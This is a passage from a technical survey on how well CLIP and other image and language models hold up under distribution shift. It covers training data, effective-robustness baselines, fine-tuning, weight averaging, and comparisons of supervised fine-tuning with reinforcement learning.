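In the 2020 survey, even accurate models trained on hundreds of millions of extra images were at most about two points above the baseline curve for ImageNetV2. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet. It was about six points above the same curve, and its lead over ordinary models was far larger on drawings and on household objects in odd positions. Later experiments traced most of this lead to the training data. Researchers still disagree about whether such data improve a model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images or just include images similar to those in the tests.

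### Matching images to captions

Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the lists for image i and caption j, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, the loss for image i is

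−ln( exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T) ),

where T is a number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, so the loss falls as an image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching term does the same for each caption. Losses that pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart are called contrastive. In OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, the task is to pick the right caption out of 32,768.

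As a zero-shot classifier, CLIP compares an image with one phrase per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It uses none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

### CLIP's results by test set

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
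|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Rendition | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Because the two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, the last column is also the difference in their effective robustness. On the ImageNetV2 curve of Andreassen and colleagues, an ordinary model with 76.2 per cent on ImageNet should score 64.2 per cent. ResNet-101 is therefore almost exactly on the curve, and CLIP has a ρ of +5.9. The difference on ImageNet-A is partly due to the choice of images that ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design as ResNet-101, had misclassified.

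OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat", like a student who revises only from past exam papers, and that CLIP can't because it never trains on the benchmark. But the same announcement reports that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover. It scored 88 per cent on MNIST's handwritten digits, whereas people score 99.75 per cent.

### Captions, prompts and the contrastive loss

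CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the source of the images, the use of captions in training, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because earlier surveys had found that models trained on smaller sets stayed on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy.

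To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had labels. For 94 per cent of these images, the text contained the name of the category. They then trained CLIP models on the images and captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same images and their labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet and 24.0 on ImageNetV2, and the curve of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 23.0 on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet score. Initialising the models with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

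This shows that captions don't make a model robust when its images come from ImageNet, but they might still matter with more varied images. Fang and colleagues therefore tested this possibility on YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP gains effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11 per cent of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. They assigned the labels with a simple text search.

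| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so a language model is not necessary for it. Captions still helped indirectly, because they supplied labels for millions of images that nobody had annotated.

Fang and colleagues tested a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred variations of the phrases used at test time, changing the templates, the category names and the number of phrases per category. Some variations surrounded the category name with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. To test the role of the contrastive loss, they evaluated several networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive methods but without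 text. These showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the source of the images. The evidence for it comes partly from ruling out the other explanations and partly from a direct comparison, in which models trained on YFCC-15M had consistently higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues describe the more diverse data as the cause. However, their experiments compare whole datasets, so they do not separate the effect of diversity from that of other differences, such as how closely each dataset resembles the tests.

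### Six sources and their mixtures

If diversity by itself made models robust, training on several sources should make them more robust than training on one. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six public collections of captioned images, drawn from Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with the same image encoder on 5 to 15 million examples from each source and compared the lines that the models formed on plots of out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy.

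Models trained on all six sources followed the same linear trend on ImageNetV2. They differed on the other tests, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the best OOD performance on ImageNet Sketch, while the Reddit collection, which is mostly photographs, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on ImageNet Rendition. A training set can thus make a model robust to one shift without making it much more robust to another.

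Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on a mix of 7.5 million examples from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. It fell on a line between those of models trained on 15 million examples from either source alone. When they used all 30 million examples, accuracy could change, but the models stayed on the intermediate line. Varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Adding a second source therefore reduced the robustness that the better source gave on a particular test.

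Combining the outputs of trained models had the same effect as mixing their training data. When Nguyen and colleagues gave equal weight to the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combination lay on the same line as models trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. Developers can therefore use less computation to predict the effect of adding a new source, by training one model on that source and combining it with an existing model instead of retraining on all the data.

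The experiments show that adding more sources does not always increase robustness. The results fit better with the idea that each source helps on tests that resemble it, though Nguyen and colleagues did not measure resemblance. They also trained most of their models on at most 15 million examples, far fewer than OpenAI used for CLIP.

### Baselines with several ID tests

All these results use ImageNet as the ID test, but ImageNet is somewhat out-of-distribution for a model trained on YFCC or LAION. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch inflates CLIP's effective robustness. A web-trained model scores lower on ImageNet than it would on images like its training data, so the baseline predicts a low OOD accuracy that the model easily exceeds.

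To demonstrate this, they compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. They built a second ID test from YFCC images held out from training, with labels taken from the captions. The line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models when ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but the order reversed when it was plotted against YFCC accuracy. Each group looked more robust when the ID test matched the other group's training data.

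Suppose, for example, that an ImageNet model scores 70 per cent on ImageNet and 50 per cent on a web test, a web model scores 50 and 70 per cent, and both score 53.1 per cent on new photographs. If ImageNet is the ID test, the ImageNet model loses about 17 points under the shift, while the web model appears to lose nothing. If the web test is used instead, the results are reversed.

Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting OOD accuracy from both ID tests together. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the baseline becomes

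β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

and the rest of the calculation stays the same. On the logit scale this baseline is a plane instead of a line. For k ID tests it generalises to

β(x_1, …, x_k) = logit⁻¹(Σ_i w_i · logit(x_i) + b).

In the invented example, setting the weights to 0.5 and b to −0.3 gives a predicted accuracy of 53.1 per cent for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

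The plane was fitted to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two, with training sets of different sizes. For ImageNet and LAION models tested on ImageNet Rendition, R² rose from 0.216 when the fit used only ImageNet accuracy to 0.982 when it used both in-distribution accuracies. Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, the same change lowered effective robustness (ρ) from +6.0 to 0.0 for the LAION models and from +2.6 to +0.8 for the YFCC models.

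An extra ID test makes a close fit easier to achieve, and the fit included the CLIP models. As a stronger check, Shi and colleagues tested models that were not used in the fit, which they downloaded from OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP. The table gives their results for the models trained on LAION.

| OOD test | ρ, ImageNet as the only ID test | ρ, ImageNet and LAION as ID tests |
|---|---|---|
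| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet Rendition | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +22.6 | +1.3 |

About 94 per cent of the average advantage disappears, and most of the rest comes from ImageNet Rendition. The problem also affects ImageNet models, whose ρ on CIFAR-10.2 fell from +3.9 to +0.6 when Shi and colleagues added ImageNet to CIFAR-10 as a second ID test.

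The adjustment can also remove a real benefit of the training data. If varied web images teach a model to recognise objects in many conditions, its accuracy on a web test will partly reflect that ability. The OOD accuracy predicted from that test will then reflect it too, and the adjustment subtracts this prediction. A model with a ρ of zero on the plane does as well out of distribution as its two ID scores predict, but the choice of training data may still have affected its OOD accuracy.

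The method requires a suitable ID test for every training set, so outsiders cannot properly apply it to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that the ID datasets are closer to each other than to the OOD tests, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tests such as ImageNet Sketch may be less OOD for a web-trained model than for an ordinary one.

### Removing similar images

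Researchers can test directly whether familiarity explains CLIP's scores by removing the familiar images from the training data and training again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by comparing test images with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found that 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04 per cent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION, but 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart there.

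They then made LAION as dissimilar to each test as ImageNet is. They measured the similarity s between two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP encodings. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z),

where z runs over ImageNet's training images. If the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, for instance, a LAION image at 0.7 had to go and one at 0.5 could stay. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images after the removal of repeats, and added ImageNet's training images to it.

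| Training images | ImageNet (%) | Sketch (%) | Rendition (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Without 8.3 million similar to Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Without 12.4 million similar to any of six tests | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

Removing the images similar to ImageNet Sketch lowered CLIP's score on that test by 5.4 points. But a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14 per cent, so CLIP was still about 31 points above that baseline. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but can't be the main explanation for it. The training data here included ImageNet, so the result is less open to the objection that ImageNet was unfamiliar to the model.

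### Removing a whole style

The removed images were close to particular test images, so many other drawings stayed in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition, whatever it depicted. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether an image kept fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98 per cent of the images classed as natural were natural.

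This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on different selections of 57 million images and tested it on versions of the standard tests without images in the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
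| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half that of the random selection, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. The missing renditions explain this drop better than the ambiguous images that the strict filter also removed. The mixture in the middle row had no ambiguous images by this filter either, yet it did as well on renditions as the random selection. The relative loss was much the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales, although they could not test this on billions of images.

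The two experiments are compatible because they removed different things. The similarity rule would remove a drawing of a dog that closely resembled a test drawing of a dog, but leave drawings of cats and chairs. The researchers' style classifiers showed that at least 6.4 per cent of the training set from the similarity experiment still consisted of renditions, compared with 7.9 per cent of LAION before the removal. CLIP could have learned what drawings look like in general from these renditions, and what dogs look like from photographs. It evidently needed examples of the test images' style, but not near copies of the images themselves.

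A model that recognises a new combination of a known style and a known object is generalising, though less impressively than one that recognises drawings without having trained on any. The models also showed some of this harder kind of generalisation. Those trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so they had learned something useful about drawings from photographs.

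The style experiment supports CLIP's robustness on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so renditions can't explain CLIP's advantage on these test sets. In the similarity experiment, removing the images closest to ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 had hardly any effect. LAION might still contain many photographs with the same odd angles and backgrounds as ObjectNet. Nobody has removed all such photographs, and it would be hard to define which ones to remove.

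### Spurious backgrounds

The usual OOD tests may also favour CLIP because researchers designed them to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset designed to test CLIP instead. It divides photographs of each animal into a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group with a plausible but unusual background, such as polar bears on grass. The drop in accuracy from the common group to the counter group is meant to measure reliance on the background.

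CLIP models trained on either OpenAI's data or LAION lost considerable accuracy on the counter group. The backgrounds had a limited effect on ImageNet models, some of which were more robust than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective offers no additional protection against spurious features, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' experiments. Larger models and better training data did reduce the problem.

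CounterAnimal was designed around CLIP's weaknesses, so it is no more neutral than a test designed around those of ImageNet models. It shows that web data have their own spurious features, but it can't establish which kind of model relies on such features more in general. *From What to How* (2025) compared the models differently, using images that CLIP wrongly and confidently assigned to ImageNet categories, along with 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet. CLIP resisted spurious features better than linear classifiers did, but was much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text inside images.

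Two papers also question whether backgrounds cause the whole drop on CounterAnimal. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model tested had a gap of more than five points between the two groups. Applying a method for isolating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two large models trained on carefully filtered web data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the animal's size in the image and confusion between similar species. The photographs in the counter group may therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds.

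### Architecture in a newer model

*CLIMP* (2026) challenges the view that data matter most. It replaces CLIP's usual transformer networks with Mamba, a different architecture, and trains on about 12 million captioned images. Its better version averaged 35.2 per cent on five ImageNet variants, two percentage points more than the best transformer in the comparison. On one of the five, ImageNet-O, it beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images. *CLIMP* presents this result as evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data.

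This result does not overturn the earlier findings. The scores are raw accuracies, so the two-point lead may reflect higher accuracy in general rather than greater robustness, and a win on one test is weak evidence against a broad pattern. Moreover, Fang and colleagues had attributed CLIP's robustness to the source of its data, not the amount.

### What counts as OOD for a web-trained model

On one reading of these experiments, broad training data are a real source of robustness. Someone who needs a classifier for drawings benefits from CLIP whether or not it has trained on drawings. People, too, recognise drawings partly because they have seen many. In line with this reading, Nguyen and colleagues define a shift as a difference between two related tests that should not affect an ideal model, rather than as a difference from the training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also keeps ImageNet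 as its reference and describes most zero-shot CLIP models as "without doubt" more robust to the usual shifts.

On the other reading, training on web data turns OOD tests into ID tests. CLIP's score on ImageNet Sketch then measures how well it handles a style that was in its training data, and gives little indication of how it would handle images of a kind that is rare online. CLIP's low score on handwritten digits fits this reading. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that data overlap explains part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and finds that CLIP is not robust to synthetic ones. The finding on synthetic shifts is weaker evidence, because in the 2020 survey robustness to such shifts predicted little about results on several natural tests.

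The style experiment strongly supports the view that training made the tests of drawings and paintings familiar. The evidence for photographs is less settled. CLIP keeps its advantage over ImageNet models even when its training data contain no renditions, but the advantage nearly vanishes on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet once the baseline also accounts for accuracy on a web test. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is useful to a developer choosing a training set, because it shows that web data raise OOD accuracy at a given ImageNet accuracy. A researcher looking for a method that generalises beyond its training data needs to compare models for which the tests are equally familiar, and CLIP has shown little advantage in that comparison.

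It may be more useful to consider how familiar a test is to a model than to classify it as ID or OOD. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), which accepts the finding about styles, examines how CLIP's performance changes as target datasets become more severely OOD. New photographs don't guarantee an unfamiliar test. A picture taken yesterday can't have a duplicate in last year's training data, but it may show a common object in a style and setting that appear millions of times in that data.

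## How fine-tuning changes effective robustness

Zero-shot CLIP is about six points above the baseline curve for ImageNetV2. Developers often fine-tune such a model on labelled examples of their own task to raise its ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues measured how this affects ρ by testing image networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data.

### The rise and fall of ρ

The pretrained networks' ρ was close to zero at the start of fine-tuning, rose to a peak, and then shrank as ID accuracy approached its final level. Networks trained from scratch stayed near the baseline curve throughout. On ImageNetV2, the pretrained networks' peak was comparable to the ρ of zero-shot CLIP. By the end of fine-tuning, ρ was about 1 point for the largest network and zero for a CLIP model with a last layer trained on ImageNet.

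Late in training, ρ fell even though both accuracies kept rising, because OOD accuracy rose by less than the baseline predicted. Stopping at the peak of ρ would therefore have given a model with lower accuracy on both tests.

The peak also comes partly from the formula for ρ. Even if a model lost no accuracy under the shift, its ρ would rise and then fall as its ID accuracy increased. On the curve for CIFAR-10.1, it would be 0.9 points at 10 per cent ID accuracy, 14.2 at 70 per cent and 3.9 at 98 per cent. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also expressed ρ as a share of the value it would have if no accuracy were lost. The peak disappeared, and the share mostly declined during fine-tuning.

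When they fine-tuned one large network on ImageNet, its effective robustness fell to zero on ImageNetV2 but stayed above zero on ObjectNet and ImageNet Rendition. They could not explain the difference.

### Pretraining data and difficult examples

Andreassen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on random fractions of a 300-million-image dataset, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness (ρ) grew with the amount of pretraining data up to about 32 million images and then levelled off, possibly because every network was trained for the same number of steps. Taori and colleagues had found that changing the amount of ImageNet data in ordinary training had no effect. Extra data may therefore help only if it comes from a different source than the task data.

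More diverse pretraining data generally gave a higher peak too, although the more diverse datasets were also larger. For models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, further training on ordinary ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

One experiment tested the effect of image difficulty by fine-tuning networks on the 5,000 easiest, 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness (ρ) but a lower final ID accuracy than the random ones. CIFAR-10.1 may contain more difficult images than CIFAR-10, so the hardest images may simply have been more like this OOD test set.

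None of their attempts to keep a high ρ at high ID accuracy worked. In one, they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data to preserve what a network had learned in pretraining. Its final ImageNet accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without the mixing, but its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared. Gradually removing the easy examples did not help either, nor did penalizing changes to the last layer's pretrained weights.

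### Images that no other model classified correctly

Images that no model in the ImageNet baseline classified correctly made up 4.8 per cent of the test set. The most accurate high-ρ network, stopped at its peak, got 237 of these right, or about 10 per cent, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8 per cent. The 237 images came from 198 categories, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. Some may have disputed labels, in which case an unusual answer could match the official label without being better.

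The result fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend, which requires that stronger models correctly classify most of the images that weaker models do. Networks with high ρ did not meet this condition, while the shift remained mild by Mania and Sra's measure. But a model can make different errors without having a high ρ. CLIP with a trained last layer still disagreed with the baseline models unusually often, even though its ρ was zero.

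### Training only the last layer

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning, which changes every layer, with training only the last layer on the pretrained features. The comparison covers ten distribution shifts, some of which appear in the table.

| Fine-tuning data | OOD data | ID, full (%) | ID, last layer (%) | OOD, full (%) | OOD, last layer (%) |
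|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another set of small photographs | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Rendition | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
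| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of all data | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

On average, full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate ID than last-layer training and about seven points less accurate OOD. Three shifts (the sketches, Rendition and ImageNet-A) account for most of the OOD gap. On the sketches, last-layer training was more accurate both ID and OOD. But on seven of the ten shifts, last-layer training had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy, so it would have a higher ρ on any baseline that rises with ID accuracy.

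Full fine-tuning had the higher OOD accuracy only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the ID tests. On the curves of Andreassen and colleagues, both methods have a ρ between −0.2 and +1.3 points on these two tests. This agrees with their finding that ρ on CIFAR-10.1 changed in much the same way under both methods.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

A hypothetical network with two inputs, x1 and x2, illustrates the mechanism that Kumar and colleagues propose. The correct output is x1 + x2. The pretrained layers compute one feature, b1·x1 + b2·x2. Both b1 and b2 start at 1, so the feature already equals the correct output. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. The input x2 is zero in every training example but varies in OOD examples.

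1. If training changes only the last layer, v rises to 1. The network then computes x1 + x2, which is correct everywhere.
2. Full fine-tuning changes v and b1 together, because the training error depends on their product. With very small steps, b1² − v² stays at 1, so the product reaches the correct value of 1 when v is 0.786 and b1 is 1.272.
3. Meanwhile b2 stays at 1, because it has no effect on examples in which x2 is zero.
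4. The network now computes x1 + 0.786·x2. It is still correct on every ID example, but it underestimates the effect of x2 on OOD examples by 21 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Full fine-tuning changes the features in the directions the training data cover and leaves the others unchanged, so a single last layer no longer fits both. Stopping early would not help in the example, because v never gets above 0.786.

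They prove a lower bound on the OOD error for linear networks with k features. If L_OOD is the mean squared error, then at every moment of full fine-tuning

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the correct weighting of the inputs, and the error in the pretrained features is at most ε. The number c measures how far those features extend into directions missing from the training data, and σ is the smallest mean square of the OOD inputs in any direction. The number φ measures how far the last layer is from the correct one when fine-tuning begins, and it is usually large if that layer starts at random values or zero.

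The bound suggests training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the small example, the first stage would set v to 1, leaving no error to distort the features. With imperfect features, the second stage can still improve the fit to the ID data. Over the ten shifts, this two-stage method averaged 85.7 per cent ID and 68.9 per cent OOD, better than either stage alone.

Measurements on real networks only partly support the theory. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear theory features in the missing directions do not move at all. The two-stage method moved both kinds of features about 20 times less. Early stopping helped little, as predicted. Even when Kumar and colleagues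 used the OOD test to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3 per cent accuracy OOD, compared with 67.1 per cent for last-layer training.

Feature distortion cannot explain every loss of ρ. Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer of their largest pretrained networks, and ρ still vanished on ImageNetV2. Feature distortion seems to matter mainly for larger shifts, and only if the pretrained features are good. Full fine-tuning could do better OOD than last-layer training when the features came from an older pretraining method.

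### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to keep some of CLIP's robustness after ordinary fine-tuning. If θ_0 is the list of all the zero-shot model's weights and θ_1 the list after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_0 + α · θ_1,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. The table gives the results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

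| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Rendition (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five OOD tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

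Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered average OOD accuracy by 4.8 points. The fifth OOD test, ImageNet Sketch, showed the same pattern. Averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning produced a model that was more accurate than either on ImageNet and all five OOD tests. Weight averaging can therefore raise both ID and OOD accuracy, even when fine-tuning alone lowers OOD accuracy.

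On the ImageNetV2 curve, ρ is +5.8 for the zero-shot model, −0.1 for the fully fine-tuned model and +1.8 for the averaged model. Averaging kept about a third of the zero-shot model's ρ on this test, at a much higher accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues had found no method that did this.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts normally gives a useless network. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two. Why this happens is still unclear for full networks. When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that, in this case, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When the two disagree,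 the average therefore tends to follow the model that is better on that kind of image.

The method also reduces the risk of choosing bad training settings. Two learning rates, which set the size of each training step, gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart, so a developer with only an ID test could not have seen the OOD difference.

On six other natural shifts, averaging weights with α at 0.5 raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over full fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The gain on new camera traps was 6.2 points, even though the zero-shot model's accuracy there was below 30 per cent. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models solving mathematics problems, mainly to keep their answers varied.

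### Question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuning by testing more than 350 language models on questions about a given passage. The ID test was SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the 15 OOD datasets included questions about news, product reviews and medical papers. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

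They fitted the baseline to fully fine-tuned models. The other models used the pretrained network in several ways:

- **Zero-shot use** gave the model only the passage and the question. These models were well above the baseline.
- **In-context learning** put a few solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. These models were also well above it.
- **Partial updates** changed a small share of the weights, or trained small added components. These models were no more robust than comparable fully fine-tuned ones.

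The failure of partial updates does not contradict Kumar and colleagues' results. Many partial-update methods add or adjust parts inside the network, so they can change its features even though they train few weights.

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned some GPT models to write out the answer, and ρ fell as they increased the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024. This comparison changes the training but not the type of model, so it is better evidence about fine-tuning than comparing large in-context models with smaller fine-tuned ones. Those two groups also differ in pretraining data, though neither architecture nor size had much effect on ρ among the fine-tuned models.

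### The diffusion classifier

A model can also have a high ρ on one shift and none on another. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned an image generator into a classifier without any fine-tuning. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, given the image's category. To classify an image x, they added random noise e to get a noisy version x_t, and chose the category c with the smallest average error

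‖e − e_θ(x_t, c)‖²,

where e_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. They repeated this up to 250 times per category with different noise. The generator had trained only on ImageNet, so extra data could not explain its results.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| ViT-L/32, a transformer | 77.9 | 64.4 | 11.9 | 32.1 |
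| Diffusion classifier | 79.1 | 66.7 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 81.2 | 69.6 | 20.8 | 39.9 |

Li and colleagues report that versions of the diffusion classifier had an effective robustness (ρ) of 15 to 25 points on ImageNet-A, but showed no advantage over ordinary models on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

Li and colleagues suggest that a generator's errors may overlap less with those of ResNet-50, the network whose mistakes determined which images went into ImageNet-A. The table gives this explanation some support. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-101 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the transformer, which differs more from ResNet-50, scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A. The diffusion classifier would appear exceptionally robust if tested only on ImageNet-A, but not if tested only on ObjectNet.

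### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have compared two ways of fine-tuning language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as for being correct. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In the navigation task, the OOD test replaced directions such as "north" with ones such as "left".

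| OOD test | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

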